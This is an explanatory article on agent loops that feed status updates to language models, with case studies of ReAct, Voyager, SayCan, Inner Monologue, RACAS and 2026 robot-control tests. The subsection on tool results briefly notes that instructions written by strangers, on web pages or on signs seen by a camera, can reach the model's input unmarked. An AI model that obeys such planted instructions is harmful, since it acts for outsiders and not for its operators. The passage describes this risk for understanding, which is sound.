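# Status-update loops for language-model agents, and how they differ from chat

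## How a status-update loop works and where it departs from chat

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Most people know these models from chat, where a person writes, the model replies, and nothing happens until the person writes again. The same model can also run in a status-update loop, without a person writing to it. Software called the harness sends the model a status update, which is a message describing the current state of a robot, a game or a shop. The harness treats the model's output as an action, carries it out, and puts the result in the next status update.

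The literature has no settled name for a status-update loop. Developers mostly call it an agent loop, as in *Agent Loop*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, and Anthropic's *agent loop*, the counterpart for its Claude models. Robotics researchers call it closed-loop planning, where "closed" means that the measured effect of one action informs the choice of the next. When a timer starts each round, as in the assistant OpenClaw, the usual word is heartbeat. These terms differ somewhat in scope. Developers' agent loop normally begins with a person's request and ends with a reply to that person, and only the part in between is a status-update loop. A patrolling robot may run its loop without a person to make a request or receive a reply.

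### What the model receives in one call

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a chat program provides the memory by resending the transcript with every message. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, demonstrates this with two versions of a chatbot. The first sent each typed line to the model by itself. When the author typed that his shirt was blue and then asked what colour it was, he got the reply that the model could not see his clothes. The second version added every line and reply to a list and sent the whole list each time, and the answer was blue.

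Each entry in that list has a role. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds what the person wrote, and the assistant role holds what the model produced earlier. The model takes one continuous text as input, so a chat template, a fixed pattern that comes with the model, joins the entries and adds marks to show where each begins and which role it has. *What Makes Modern Day LLMs Agentic* (2025) demonstrates this step for Qwen3, a small open model, using a system message that sets up a weather bot and a user message about the temperature in Paris. A single function call turns the two messages into the model's input. Educated Guesswork printed the finished text for several models. The marks differ between developers. The input for Gemma, an open model from Google, for example, ends with the mark that opens the model's own turn. The model continues the text from there,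 and the continuation is the reply.

Nothing in this system checks who wrote the text under the user label, so a program can supply it as easily as a person can.

For the model to do anything besides write prose, the harness needs a way to recognise an action. This is usually a tool call, a piece of structured output that the harness executes. The harness first adds a description of each available function to the input: its name, its arguments, and a sentence about what it does. The model can then output a request to run, say, `read_temperature` with the argument "living room". The harness runs the function and calls the model again with the conversation so far plus the result. Posit's *How it works*, a tutorial for programmers, begins by correcting most newcomers' assumption that the model runs the function itself. In its demonstration, `read_temperature` returned 25 every time without reading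 a thermometer, and the model received the same input as it would have from a real sensor reading 25.

Interfaces differ in the role they assign to a tool's result when returning it to the model. A tutorial from the University of Cambridge uses a separate "tool" role, and each tool message carries an identifier that links it to the request it answers. Strands Agents has only two roles, user and assistant, and puts tool results inside user messages. In its documentation's example of an agent loop, the model requests a calculator for 25 × 48, and the answer, 1200, comes back in a message whose role is "user". Anthropic's documentation likewise describes a UserMessage type, which its software emits after every tool execution and for anything a person types in.

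So a battery reading can arrive where a person's words would. In the Strands example, a label inside the message still marks the reading as a tool result. But the harness sends many status updates without any request, because a second has passed or a sensor has changed, so they have no tool call identifier to carry. The simple option is to write the reading as plain text in the user role, but then nothing in the message format distinguishes it from a person's message. Text that strangers wrote, on a web page or on a sign in front of a camera, can enter the input the same way, along with any instructions it contains.

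### The loop

In outline, a harness does the following.

```
history = empty
result  = none
repeat:
    state  = read sensors, clock, accounts
    update = goal + state + result
    input  = instructions + selection from history + update
    output = call model with input
    action = find a valid command in output
    if there is one:  result = execute action
    otherwise:        result = "no valid command"
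    add update and output to history
    stop if the goal is met, the step limit is reached,
         or someone outside has cancelled
```

A turn is one pass through the loop's body, with one input to the model and one output from it. Observations are the text, numbers or images that come from the environment, and the update is the message that carries them.

A status-update loop can be simple. In *AI versus a Grue*, Camden (2026) used a prompt of a few short paragraphs to have a model play the old text adventure Zork. The model receives the game's current output and returns a single command. Much of the prompt is there to prevent conversational habits, telling the model to give the command without explanation or any other text. Camden also asks it to avoid repeatedly returning to the same location, which suggests that models in such loops tend to repeat themselves. The tutorial's finished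 agent, a general one with tools and several rounds of execution, is fewer than 350 lines long.

### What the designer has to decide

The model can observe its surroundings only through the update, so missing information can mislead it, as two programming faults show. In the tutorial, a function that turned on the heating at first returned an empty text. The model (mistral-small, with about 20 billion parameters) called the function, then replied that it had no means of controlling a heater. The remedy was to make the function return the sentence "The heat is now on". Entropic Thoughts' *Getting an LLM to Play Text Adventures* describes the other fault, which occurred while Claude models were connected to a game called *9:05*. At one point the game required a yes or no, but an error in the connecting script dropped the line that said so, and every command then seemed to produce nothing. Over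 the following turns, the model's notes emptied until they listed its location as unknown, and its commands were reduced to HELP, START and RESTART. Play resumed as soon as the script was fixed. A broken connection and an environment in which nothing happens look the same in the model's input.

The designer must also choose a context policy, the rule for what the harness keeps, summarises or drops between turns. A policy is needed because the context window, which is everything the model can take into account in one call, is finite. The simplest policy keeps everything, so the model sees every earlier action and result. On long tasks, according to Strands Agents, either the history outgrows the window and the model provider returns an error, or performance drops before then because old and irrelevant messages crowd the input. Its default remedy is a sliding window, which drops the oldest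 messages. Other remedies are to summarise the history or to split the job into pieces that each start with a fresh context.

Entropic Thoughts tried a shorter input, which held only the result of the last command and a scratchpad of whatever the model had written on the previous turn. The model chose what to note down, and it chose badly. In the game, the player has to drop a gold watch on the floor before taking a shower. The model looked for a better place, examined the sink, the toilet and the shower, and then started over, with no record that it had already checked them. Eventually its notes listed finding a place for the watch as the aim of the game. In another run, the notes listed an item that the player did not have. The game returned an error, but the model's next output followed the notes, and it kept alternating between the same two commands. The author then required a log of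 the last twenty actions and answers to a fixed set of questions about goals and unsolved puzzles, which prevented many of the short loops.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may well write better notes. But any model loses what the policy drops, and the earlier outputs that the policy keeps, including mistakes, influence the model's later ones. This effect, called self-conditioning, is a reason not to keep a full record.

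Speed is another constraint. The control rate is the number of decisions a controller makes per second, in hertz (Hz). If a harness waits for each reply before sending the next request, the model's response time limits the control rate, so a four-second call caps it at 0.25 Hz. Anthropic measured such rates in its 2026 tests of chat models driving robots. Legs and arms need correction far more often than once every four seconds, so robot builders often place a motor policy beneath the language model. A motor policy is a separately trained network that turns a command such as "walk forward" into joint movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a motor policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements.

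A slow model call matters only if the environment keeps changing during the call. Zork waits for the next command, but Minecraft keeps running, so the harness of Voyager, an early Minecraft agent, pauses the game server while the model computes. A physical environment can't be paused. If a robot rolls at half a metre per second during a four-second call, it is two metres from the position in its status update when the answer arrives. The designer can halt the robot during each call, let faster, lower-level software handle obstacles, or put a time stamp in the update so that the delay at least appears in the input.

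The last part of the loop is the stopping rule. Strands Agents lists seven reasons a model call can end, and only one of them, a tool request, keeps the loop going. The loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool, and the tutorial's program stops at the same point. That rule suits a loop where a person is waiting for the reply. When nobody is waiting, any plain sentence or question without a tool call would end the run. The harness can instead treat such a reply as a failed turn and send another update, but then it needs another way to stop: a test in code for whether the goal is met, an explicit stop command, or a limit on turns.

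Someone outside the loop may also cancel it. In Strands Agents, a cancellation takes effect between steps, but a function that has already started will finish unless its author wrote it to check for the signal. This is a nuisance with a slow database query, but if the function drives a motor, the designer has to provide a way to stop the machine as well as the loop.

### ReAct and Voyager

Two older systems set the pattern. Yao, Zhao and their co-authors at Princeton and Google gave the loop the form that most later systems adapt. As Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write it down, an agent at step t receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is the running record

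cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

ReAct extends the standard description of an agent in an environment by enlarging the set of actions A to include the set of all language L. An action from L is called a "thought". It doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought. In the prompt for the household game ALFWorld, one of the paper's test environments, the model writes that a lettuce is most likely in the fridge or on the dining table. The next line is "OK.", followed by a real command, `go to fridge 1`.

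Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with no chat roles. They gave it plain text containing one or two worked examples, and it continued the text. The loop therefore began as plain-text continuation, and chat formatting was added later.

On 134 unseen ALFWorld games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 per cent and the best prompt without thoughts in 45 per cent. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. With ReAct, however, the model can get stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The paper classes this pattern, which is specific to ReAct, as faulty reasoning, a category that accounted for 47 per cent of the 50 failed runs examined from a question-answering test. The researchers suspected that the repetition came from always choosing the most likely next word. They also limited runs to seven steps on this test and five on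 a fact-checking test, because more steps did not improve results.

Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts cause the improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which the gain on tasks like ALFWorld came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than from alternating thought with action or from the content of the thoughts. Small changes to those examples, such as substituting synonyms, were enough to disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why models plan better, but not to the loop itself, since a prompt without thoughts runs through the same cycle of observation and action. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, still presents ReAct as the general paradigm, with context, action and observation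 defined as they were in 2022.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge a debt to Inner Monologue, a robot system of the same year, which they call the first such closed loop. Their own agent's observations were sentences from a game or a web page. A year later, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used a fully developed status block, a form with fixed fields that the harness fills in afresh each time. GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs, which a code library turned into movement. The input listed the biome (the type of landscape), the time of day, blocks within a distance of 32, nearby creatures from nearest to farthest, health and hunger on scales up to 20, position as three coordinates, equipment, the contents of the 36 inventory slots, and any known chests. It also included the last program, its error messages, the game's chat log and a critique from a separate GPT-4 call that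 judged whether the task was done.

This prompt shows several of the choices described above. To save on tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, Wang and colleagues kept no running conversation. They sent one system message and one user message each time, so every call opened a new exchange. The inner loop allowed four attempts at a task before moving to a different one, and the outer loop had no end. The prompt that selected the next task included health, hunger and time of day only after the bot had completed fifteen tasks.

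The prompt casts GPT-4 as a helpful assistant who tells "me" what to do next in Minecraft, and it explains the health field with "Higher than 15 means I'm healthy." The "me" is a bot controlled by a script, not a human player. GPT-4 was trained for conversation, and the designers wrote the bot's status update as a message from a player asking for advice.

Voyager collected 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting. The status block cannot alone explain this result. Wang and colleagues gave the same readings to ReAct, a method designed for text tasks that they had adapted to Minecraft themselves, and it never made even a wooden tool in three runs. Both systems are now outdated, and their scores provide little evidence about present models.

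### A delivery robot, three turns

The robot and the model's outputs in this example are invented. The robot carries parcels in an office building, and its harness sends the following lines in the system role at the start of every call.

```
You operate a delivery robot in an office building.
Each message gives the robot's current state.
Reply with one command and nothing else:
drive_to(place), wait(seconds), open_hatch(), return_to_base()
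```

The status update follows in the user role. The context policy keeps nothing older than the last action and its result, so these lines and the update are the complete input. At the first turn the update is:

```
time: 14:02:10
goal: deliver parcel 7 to room 214
position: mail room
battery: 41%
hatch: closed, parcel 7 inside
last action: none
result: none
```

The model outputs `drive_to("room 214")`. The harness passes the destination to the navigation software and makes no further call until the robot stops, three and a half minutes later. Then it sends:

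```
time: 14:05:48
goal: deliver parcel 7 to room 214
position: corridor B, outside room 214
battery: 33%
hatch: closed, parcel 7 inside
last action: drive_to("room 214")
result: arrived. Door of room 214 is closed.
```

The output is `wait(60)`, and a minute later the third update goes out:

```
time: 14:06:51
goal: deliver parcel 7 to room 214
position: corridor B, outside room 214
battery: 32%
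hatch: closed, parcel 7 inside
last action: wait(60)
result: done. Door of room 214 is closed.
```

Suppose the model now outputs: "The door is still closed. Should I leave the parcel at reception instead?" The question is sensible, but nobody receives it. The harness searches the output for one of its four commands, finds none, and writes "no valid command" into the result line of the fourth update. Meanwhile, the robot stays in the corridor, using up its battery. To allow questions, the designer would have to add a command such as `ask(person, text)` and decide what the robot does until a reply comes.

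Suppose instead that the third output is `wait(60)` again. The fourth update would then differ from the third only in the time and the battery level. The same would be true of the update after the tenth wait, because this context policy keeps no count of waits. A model could therefore act reasonably at every turn and still keep waiting outside room 214 all afternoon. Adding a line such as "waits so far: 10" or a longer history to the input would supply the missing information.

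Suppose an employee in the mail room makes the same request in a chat. The employee types that parcel 7 has to go to room 214, that the robot is outside with 32 per cent of its battery left and that the door is closed, then asks what would be best. The model may produce the same question that failed in the loop, whether reception would do instead. In a chat this is a good answer, because the employee can say yes, mention that the occupant is back at three, or walk upstairs and knock. The employee also knows how long the robot has been standing there, even if nobody types it in. If the model produces a foolish suggestion, such as opening the hatch and leaving the parcel in an empty corridor, a person has to accept it before the robot acts.

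Products mix the two arrangements. For example, a chat assistant that searches the web before replying runs a short loop between the person's message and its answer. The table compares the pure cases.

| | Chat-style use | Status-update loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | A person, who chooses what to mention | A program, which fills in the fields its designer chose |
| What counts as an answer | Any text the person can use, including a question or a refusal | Output that the harness can execute; other text has no effect, or ends the run |
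| Who can be asked a question | The person who wrote the last message | Nobody, unless the designer provides a command for it |
| What ends the exchange | The person stops writing | A goal test, a stop command, a step limit, an outside cancellation or a fault |
| What an error costs | A poor reply, which the person can ignore or correct before acting on it | An action already carried out, whose consequences are in the next update |

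## Inner Monologue and later robots that plan in words

Google researchers used large language models to direct physical robots in 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. A model could already describe how to clean up a spilled drink, but its plan might require a vacuum cleaner that the robot did not have or could not operate. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a system for a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. SayCan is not quite a status-update loop, because its language model never receives the result of the last action. Inner Monologue added that information a few months later.

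### SayCan multiplies usefulness by feasibility

The robot has a library of skills, each with a short label such as "find an apple" or "go to the table". SayCan doesn't let the language model write the next step freely. Instead, the model (PaLM, the same one as in ReAct) gives the probability of each label as the next line of a plan for the user's instruction. A second network, called a value function, takes the camera image and estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. The system multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

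score(skill) = p(label | instruction, earlier steps) × p(success | current state, label)

The value function's output estimates the probability that a skill will succeed, because Ahn and colleagues trained it with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose a user asks for an apple while the robot is in an empty corner of the kitchen. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Skill | Model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
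|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apple in view | pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| No apple in view | find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| After a failed grasp | pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| After a failed grasp | bring it to you | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.595 |

By itself, the language model would start by picking up an apple that isn't there. The value function lowers that skill's score enough that the robot searches first. It finds the apple and reaches for it, but fails to grasp it. SayCan adds the label of every skill it runs to the plan, whatever the outcome, so the model's input now includes "pick up the apple" and the natural next step is to bring it to the user. The camera still shows an apple on the counter, and the value function still rates a grasp as likely to succeed. But even a guaranteed grasp would score only 0.02, so the robot drives to the user with an empty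 gripper. A value function that accounted for the empty gripper might prevent the trip, but the language model would still have no record of the failure. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

Human raters judged plans and executions separately for 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, they accepted 84 per cent of the plans and 74 per cent of the executions. In a real office kitchen, they accepted 81 and 60 per cent, so about a quarter of the good plans failed when the robot tried to carry them out. Without the value function, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 per cent. It fell from 64 to 18 per cent on instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's current state, such as a task already partly done.

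### Inner Monologue writes the outcome into the prompt

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, kept the library of skills but turned the prompt into a running log, to which other programs, and sometimes people, add text as the robot works. After the failed grasp, the log might continue like this:

```
1. find an apple
2. pick up the apple [success: no] [scene: apple, tea]
3. pick up the apple
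4. bring it to you
```

The brackets in line 2 hold two kinds of feedback. Success detection reports whether the last skill succeeded. In the kitchen, a trained classifier compared camera images from before and after the skill, and the system added a note only when the classifier detected a failure. Passive scene description arrives without a request and in a fixed form, here a list of visible objects. In a simulated version, it could also list the sub-goals achieved so far.

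The model can also put its own question into the log, which Huang and colleagues call active scene description. Here, each planned step ends in either "and continue" or "and ask". After "and ask", the model writes a question, such as which drink the user would like, and a person answers it. The invented delivery robot in the previous section had no command for asking questions. The researchers demonstrated these questions only in a case study, so the success rates below concern the other kinds of feedback.

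Much of the text in Inner Monologue comes from detectors and people rather than the language model. The researchers also wrote the start of the kitchen prompt, in which the robot greets the reader and introduces itself, and more than a dozen worked examples for PaLM to continue. The robot's first-person voice is therefore poor evidence of how the model represents its own situation.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. The first was a simulated table with up to four blocks and three bowls, where they added random noise to the camera image, the grasp and the placement. The planner was a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which is small by current standards. Given only a list of the objects, it put the blocks in bowls of matching colour in 56 per cent of 50 runs. Reports on whether each action had succeeded raised this to 70 per cent, and lists of completed sub-goals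 raised it to 82 per cent. Neither kind of feedback helped when the task was to move all the blocks to one corner or side, where the three figures were 30, 28 and 30 per cent.

In simulation, the researchers also tested a motor policy that ran without a language model and had been trained on four of the eight tasks. It succeeded at putting all the blocks in one bowl 94 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Inner Monologue, as long as it received an outside signal when it was time to stop. It scored zero on all four tasks it had not been trained on. Planning in words was thus most useful for new combinations of familiar movements.

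Inner Monologue tested a real robot arm on two tabletop tasks, finishing a stack of three blocks and sorting toy fruit from bottles. Two of the blocks were already stacked, which hid the lower one from the camera. The researchers also shifted the arm's grasps at random to cause failures. A planner that received the object list only at the start succeeded in 20 per cent of runs. Updating the list after each action raised this to 45 per cent, success detection alone to 40, and the two together to 90. Without the updated list, the planner left the hidden block out of its plan, and without success detection it didn't try again after the arm dropped a block.

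The kitchen tests used SayCan as the baseline. In half of the conditions, people deliberately interfered to make skills fail. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | SayCan | With success detection | With success detection and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking things up | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Picking up and driving | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Picking things up, with interference | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
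| Picking up and driving, with interference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| All tasks | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 |

SayCan's performance nearly collapsed under interference, as the apple example would suggest. Feedback restored much of it, but not all, because a planner can only order another attempt by the same motor policy. The 120 evaluations were split among several methods, tasks and conditions, so each figure comes from few runs and the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable. People wrote the object lists, so the lists were better than a robot could have produced alone. When the researchers tried two automatic detectors on kitchen scenes, the one with the better overall accuracy missed 28 per cent of the objects.

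Feedback can introduce new errors. If the success detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot repeats a finished step. After a false report of success, the planner moves on as if the step had worked, as SayCan did. In some runs the planner had correct information but still called for objects that were not in the scene. It also recovered from some problems that no worked example had covered. In one task, the robot had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, but the researchers had made one block too heavy to lift. Once the log included a hint that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task.

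### A slow planner above a fast motor policy

Inner Monologue's language model chooses a new step only after a skill has ended. If an apple rolls while the arm is reaching for it, the motor policy has to correct the movement. Many later systems explicitly separate the slow planner from the fast motor policy. These systems differ in what the planner sends to the motor policy.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a planning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning". It breaks a task into steps and sends each one in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces the movements. Anthropic's 2026 tests include a similar arrangement, with general chat models supervising a VLA. Butter-Bench, an office-robot test, scores ER 1.5 as a planner without the VLA.

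Figure's *Helix*, a system for the company's humanoid robots, passes a vector (a list of numbers) between its two models instead of words. A vision-language model takes in camera images, wrist and finger positions, and a plain-language command, and condenses the task-relevant information into the vector. A network of 80 million parameters combines the vector with fresh camera images to control the upper body, including individual fingers, at 200 Hz. A controller running at that rate would issue 800 commands during a four-second call to a chat model. Helix also estimates the percentage of the task completed, which partly serves the same purpose as Inner Monologue's success detector, but the estimate comes from the same system that performs the task.

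The number of layers has since grown. *Slow Token, Fast Action*, a newsletter article by atomsfrontier, reports that Helix 02, released in January 2026, adds a small network for balance and posture that runs at 1,000 Hz and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-tuned code. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, from April 2026, splits a three-billion-parameter model into a reasoning part and a movement part. The reasoning part outputs short, abstract action tokens, which the movement part combines with live joint readings.

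Sentences make the robot easier to supervise than vectors do, because a person can read "put the mug in the sink" and spot a mistake before the arm moves. But a vector may carry details of a scene that a short sentence would lose. *Fast-in-Slow*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, argues that when the slow and fast parts are separate models, the fast one can't make full use of what the slow one learned in training. It proposes building the fast part inside the slow one.

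### RACAS: separate models for looking, deciding and remembering

A robot that can safely stop between actions has less need for a fast layer, and in two research designs from 2026 a language model chooses every action. *RACAS* (Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to run very different robots without retraining. An engineer adapts it by writing three text files that describe the robot, its permitted actions and the task.

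Each turn involves several model calls. A controller first writes a question about the scene, based on what the task needs at that moment. A monitor for each camera answers in prose from the current image. The controller then reasons about the answers and picks one action. After the robot moves, a memory curator updates a written summary of the surroundings, the robot's position, important past commands and the state of the task. The questions resemble Inner Monologue's active scene description, but a vision model answers them instead of a person, and does so on every turn.

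The curator is an elaborate context policy. The controller starts each turn with a fresh context containing the summary, a history of its actions and an estimate of how far the robot has moved. The curator rewrites the summary each time instead of adding to it, so it can merge repetitions, settle contradictions and drop details that no longer matter. It also updates directions as the robot moves, so an object recorded as "in front" becomes "front-right" after a move to the left.

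Ashley and colleagues ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The robots were a wheeled vehicle, an underwater vehicle and a jointed limb too new for the models to have known about. In every test, the target started out of view.

| Robot and task | Runs | Average actions | With random actions | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb: find a fire extinguisher | 30 | 9.6 | 22.1 | 3 |
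| Wheeled robot, simulated: reach a fire extinguisher | 10 | 16.4 | 25.0 | 10 |
| Wheeled robot, real: reach a fire extinguisher | 10 | 25.8 | not run | 7 |
| Underwater vehicle, small tank: reach a green box | 10 | 14.0 | not run | 5 |
| Underwater vehicle, large pool: reach blue boxes | 5 | 19.2 | not run | about 5 |

RACAS completed every task. The researchers ended random runs after 25 actions, so the random baseline's score of exactly 25 probably means that the simulated robot never reached the extinguisher by chance. Random movement is a weak baseline for a search, and a scripted sweep of the room would have been more informative. With RACAS, the robot spent most of its time finding any trace of the target. Once the target was visible, the robot drove towards it in an almost straight line.

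The results therefore support a fairly narrow claim, that models with no robot-specific training can search for an object and approach it in quite different robot bodies. None of the tasks involved picking anything up. Each action took 5 to 10 seconds (a control rate of 0.1 to 0.2 Hz), mostly spent waiting for the models. The robots had no depth sensor, and the system sometimes overestimated or underestimated the risk of a collision.

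The robot tests don't show how much the memory curator contributed, because they include no comparison without it. Ashley and colleagues tested it separately on a version of blackjack with a target of 42 instead of 21. The model knew only that the target lay between 12 and 100 and had to infer it from wins and losses. They compared the curator with a plain record of earlier outputs and with no memory, and report that the curator kept performance high over repeated updates. This is encouraging, but remembering one hidden number is much easier than keeping track of a room.

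### "Flexible but still Fragile": a model that has to ask for the state

In RACAS, the harness supplies new observations on every turn. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control: Flexible but still Fragile*, gave the model more control over when to observe. Their planner, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, has tools for getting a snapshot of the robot's surroundings, checking for unexpected events, carrying out a single action, and writing down its reasoning. They prompt it to look before acting and to refresh its information afterwards, but the model decides when to call each tool.

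The snapshot contains short statements that ordinary software derives from sensor data, for example that a relay is on table 1 or that the battery is "okay", "low" or "critical". The model never handles images or coordinates. This keeps its input compact, but a snapshot can go out of date as soon as the robot moves or a person moves something.

A small model sorts incoming speech into conversation, which goes to a chatbot, and instructions, which go to the planner. The system needed another model, a critic, because the planner would sometimes explain how to do a feasible task and then stop without trying it, behavior that suits chat. The critic reads the log, distinguishes real attempts from talk, and can prompt the planner to continue. It also has to let the planner stop when the robot has made a reasonable effort and failed, or it would keep prompting hopeless attempts.

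The researchers tested Mobipick, an indoor robot with an arm on a mobile base, as it worked among three tables. They describe what happened but give no success rates, so the study shows which failures occur but not how often.

Mobipick usually managed to put a multimeter in a box and take the box to another table, but sometimes it put the box down without checking for free space. In a longer task, it had to bring every object to one table, and it packed several things into the box to save trips. It then placed the box based on an old view of the table. This worked because there was still plenty of room. Later it went back to check that nothing remained.

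A test of planning ahead went better. The robot had to move a box with a multimeter inside, and it was not allowed to place anything on a table it had not inspected. Inspecting a table while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out, so the planner had the robot inspect the destination table before fetching the box.

The clearest failure followed a vague request for any tool that could drive a screw. The planner chose a screwdriver over a power drill because it was lighter, although the prompt included a warning that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The planner detected the stop through an event check and correctly waited. When the user released the stop, the robot went back to the screwdriver until the user asked for the drill.

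The researchers moved the system to Valdemar, a farm robot, in about a day, but tested that version only in simulation. The robot visited five locations and scanned the plants at each. When its battery ran low during another mission, it returned to its shelter, recharged and resumed where it had left off. Nobody had specified a charge level, and the planner's target varied between runs, typically 80, 90 or 100 per cent. The planner refused instructions to fly to Paris and to do a somersault, but when asked for the somersault, it offered driving patterns that the robot couldn't perform either. Such offers were harmless because the robot could carry out only commands on a permitted list.

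The planner checked for events irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the prompt did not fix this. Even perfect timing would leave delays, because the planner can check only between actions. If the battery becomes low just after a long drive begins, the robot keeps moving away from its charger until the drive ends. Lima and colleagues propose either running the event monitor alongside the actions and making the actions cancellable, or dividing long actions into shorter ones.

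### Writing a program or calling one tool at a time

A designer can reduce the number of model calls by having the model write a short program for several movements at once. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) compared this with step-by-step tool calls. In both versions, a ReAct-style planner issued one subtask at a time, such as putting a lemon in the trash. An executor then either wrote Python code for the whole subtask or made tool calls one at a time, receiving each result before making the next call. The benchmark has 54 instructions for a robot arm, covering nine tasks worded six ways each. Some wordings require inference, such as those that identify the lemon only as the sourest fruit.

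The strongest of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.1, fully solved 46 of the 54 tasks with code and 47 with tool calls. Code took an average of 33 seconds per task, and tool calls took 83. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much more from working step by step with tool calls, solving 40 tasks instead of 25, while GPT-5 solved 38 instead of 44. These counts imply lower success rates than those in the paper's summary, which gives half credit for partly solved tasks.

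The test probably understates the value of going step by step. Its simplified environment returned placeholder positions and counted any correctly formatted movement as successful, and a panel of three language models judged the resulting sequence of actions. A tool call could therefore reveal a wrong object name but not a failed movement, such as dropping a lemon. In Inner Monologue's experiments, failed movements were the main reason to read the result before choosing the next action.

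For small models, the format mattered more than the feedback. Falcon-H1-7B fully solved 37 tasks when it wrote code and none when it used tool calls. Models of this size often failed at chains of consecutive calls. Mistral-7B fully solved no tasks in either version, often because it wrote the entire plan and a final answer in one output instead of giving a single action and waiting for the result.

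## Anthropic's 2026 tests of chat models driving robots

For most of the robots described so far, the language model chose from a library of skills that already worked. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on that help. They connected the same chat models to robots in several ways, from setting the force at each joint to steering a robot whose own software handled the walking. The report, which Anthropic published on 9 July 2026, compares twelve models from five developers.

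The simplest systems were three simulated toys: a pendulum to balance, a one-legged hopper, and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game. The researchers invented TwinFlipper because the other two problems appear often in training data. The larger simulated systems were a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a humanoid Unitree G1 with 29, and a fixed-base Franka Panda arm with 7. The researchers also used a physical Go2.

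| Interface | What the model supplies | What works out the individual movements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Torques, forces or small hand movements, one step at a time | The model |
| Code control | A Python function that turns readings into actions | The function |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | The network that comes out of the training |
| Policy control | Commands such as a walking speed, or corrections to a proposed arm movement | An existing motor policy |

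A composite score averages normalised results over every body and task except the navigation tests. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest score, 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview the highest, 0.389. The score combines quantities such as balancing time, hopping speed and completed tasks, so it is not a success rate. It also doesn't show large differences between interfaces. GPT-5.4 did rather poorly at TwinFlipper when it moved the flippers itself or wrote code to move them, but it was the only model that consistently trained a good network for the game.

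Each interface had one prompt template, which the harness filled in with details such as the number of joints, the robot's mass, the force limits and the observation fields. The researchers did not adapt the wording to individual models, so better prompts might raise some scores. Most combinations of model and setting had 35 trials. At a 50% success rate, that gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so small gaps between models mean little. Anthropic, which ran the tests, made six of the twelve models.

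### One reply spans hundreds of control steps

A legged robot needs about 83 decisions a second to stay upright, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of control steps that pass during one reply:

83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208

83 ÷ 0.2 = 415

With one or two images in the input, a turn usually took 5 to 15 seconds, or 415 to 1,245 steps. At a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and 60 seconds is nearly 5,000 steps. A robot that began to tip would fall long before the correction arrived.

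Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator during each call in the direct-control and code-control tests, as Voyager's harness paused Minecraft. Without the pause, every model would have failed simply because it responded too slowly. With the pause, two simulated seconds of balancing at 83 Hz take 7 to 14 minutes to run if the model makes each of the 166 decisions itself.

The direct-control results are thus an upper bound, an estimate of what these models could do if they were a few hundred times faster and otherwise unchanged. Because the simulation is paused, the readings are still accurate when the model's answer arrives. On a real robot they can be out of date by then, so the tests don't show whether a model can allow for its own delay.

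Code control also avoids the problem, because the model writes a controller that then runs at full speed without further replies. The arm needs these remedies less, because it stands on a fixed base and doesn't fall over while it waits. The report's main text treats the arm's results as coming from a paused simulator too, but the appendix describes the simulator as continuing to run between calls.

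### Moving joints and hands directly

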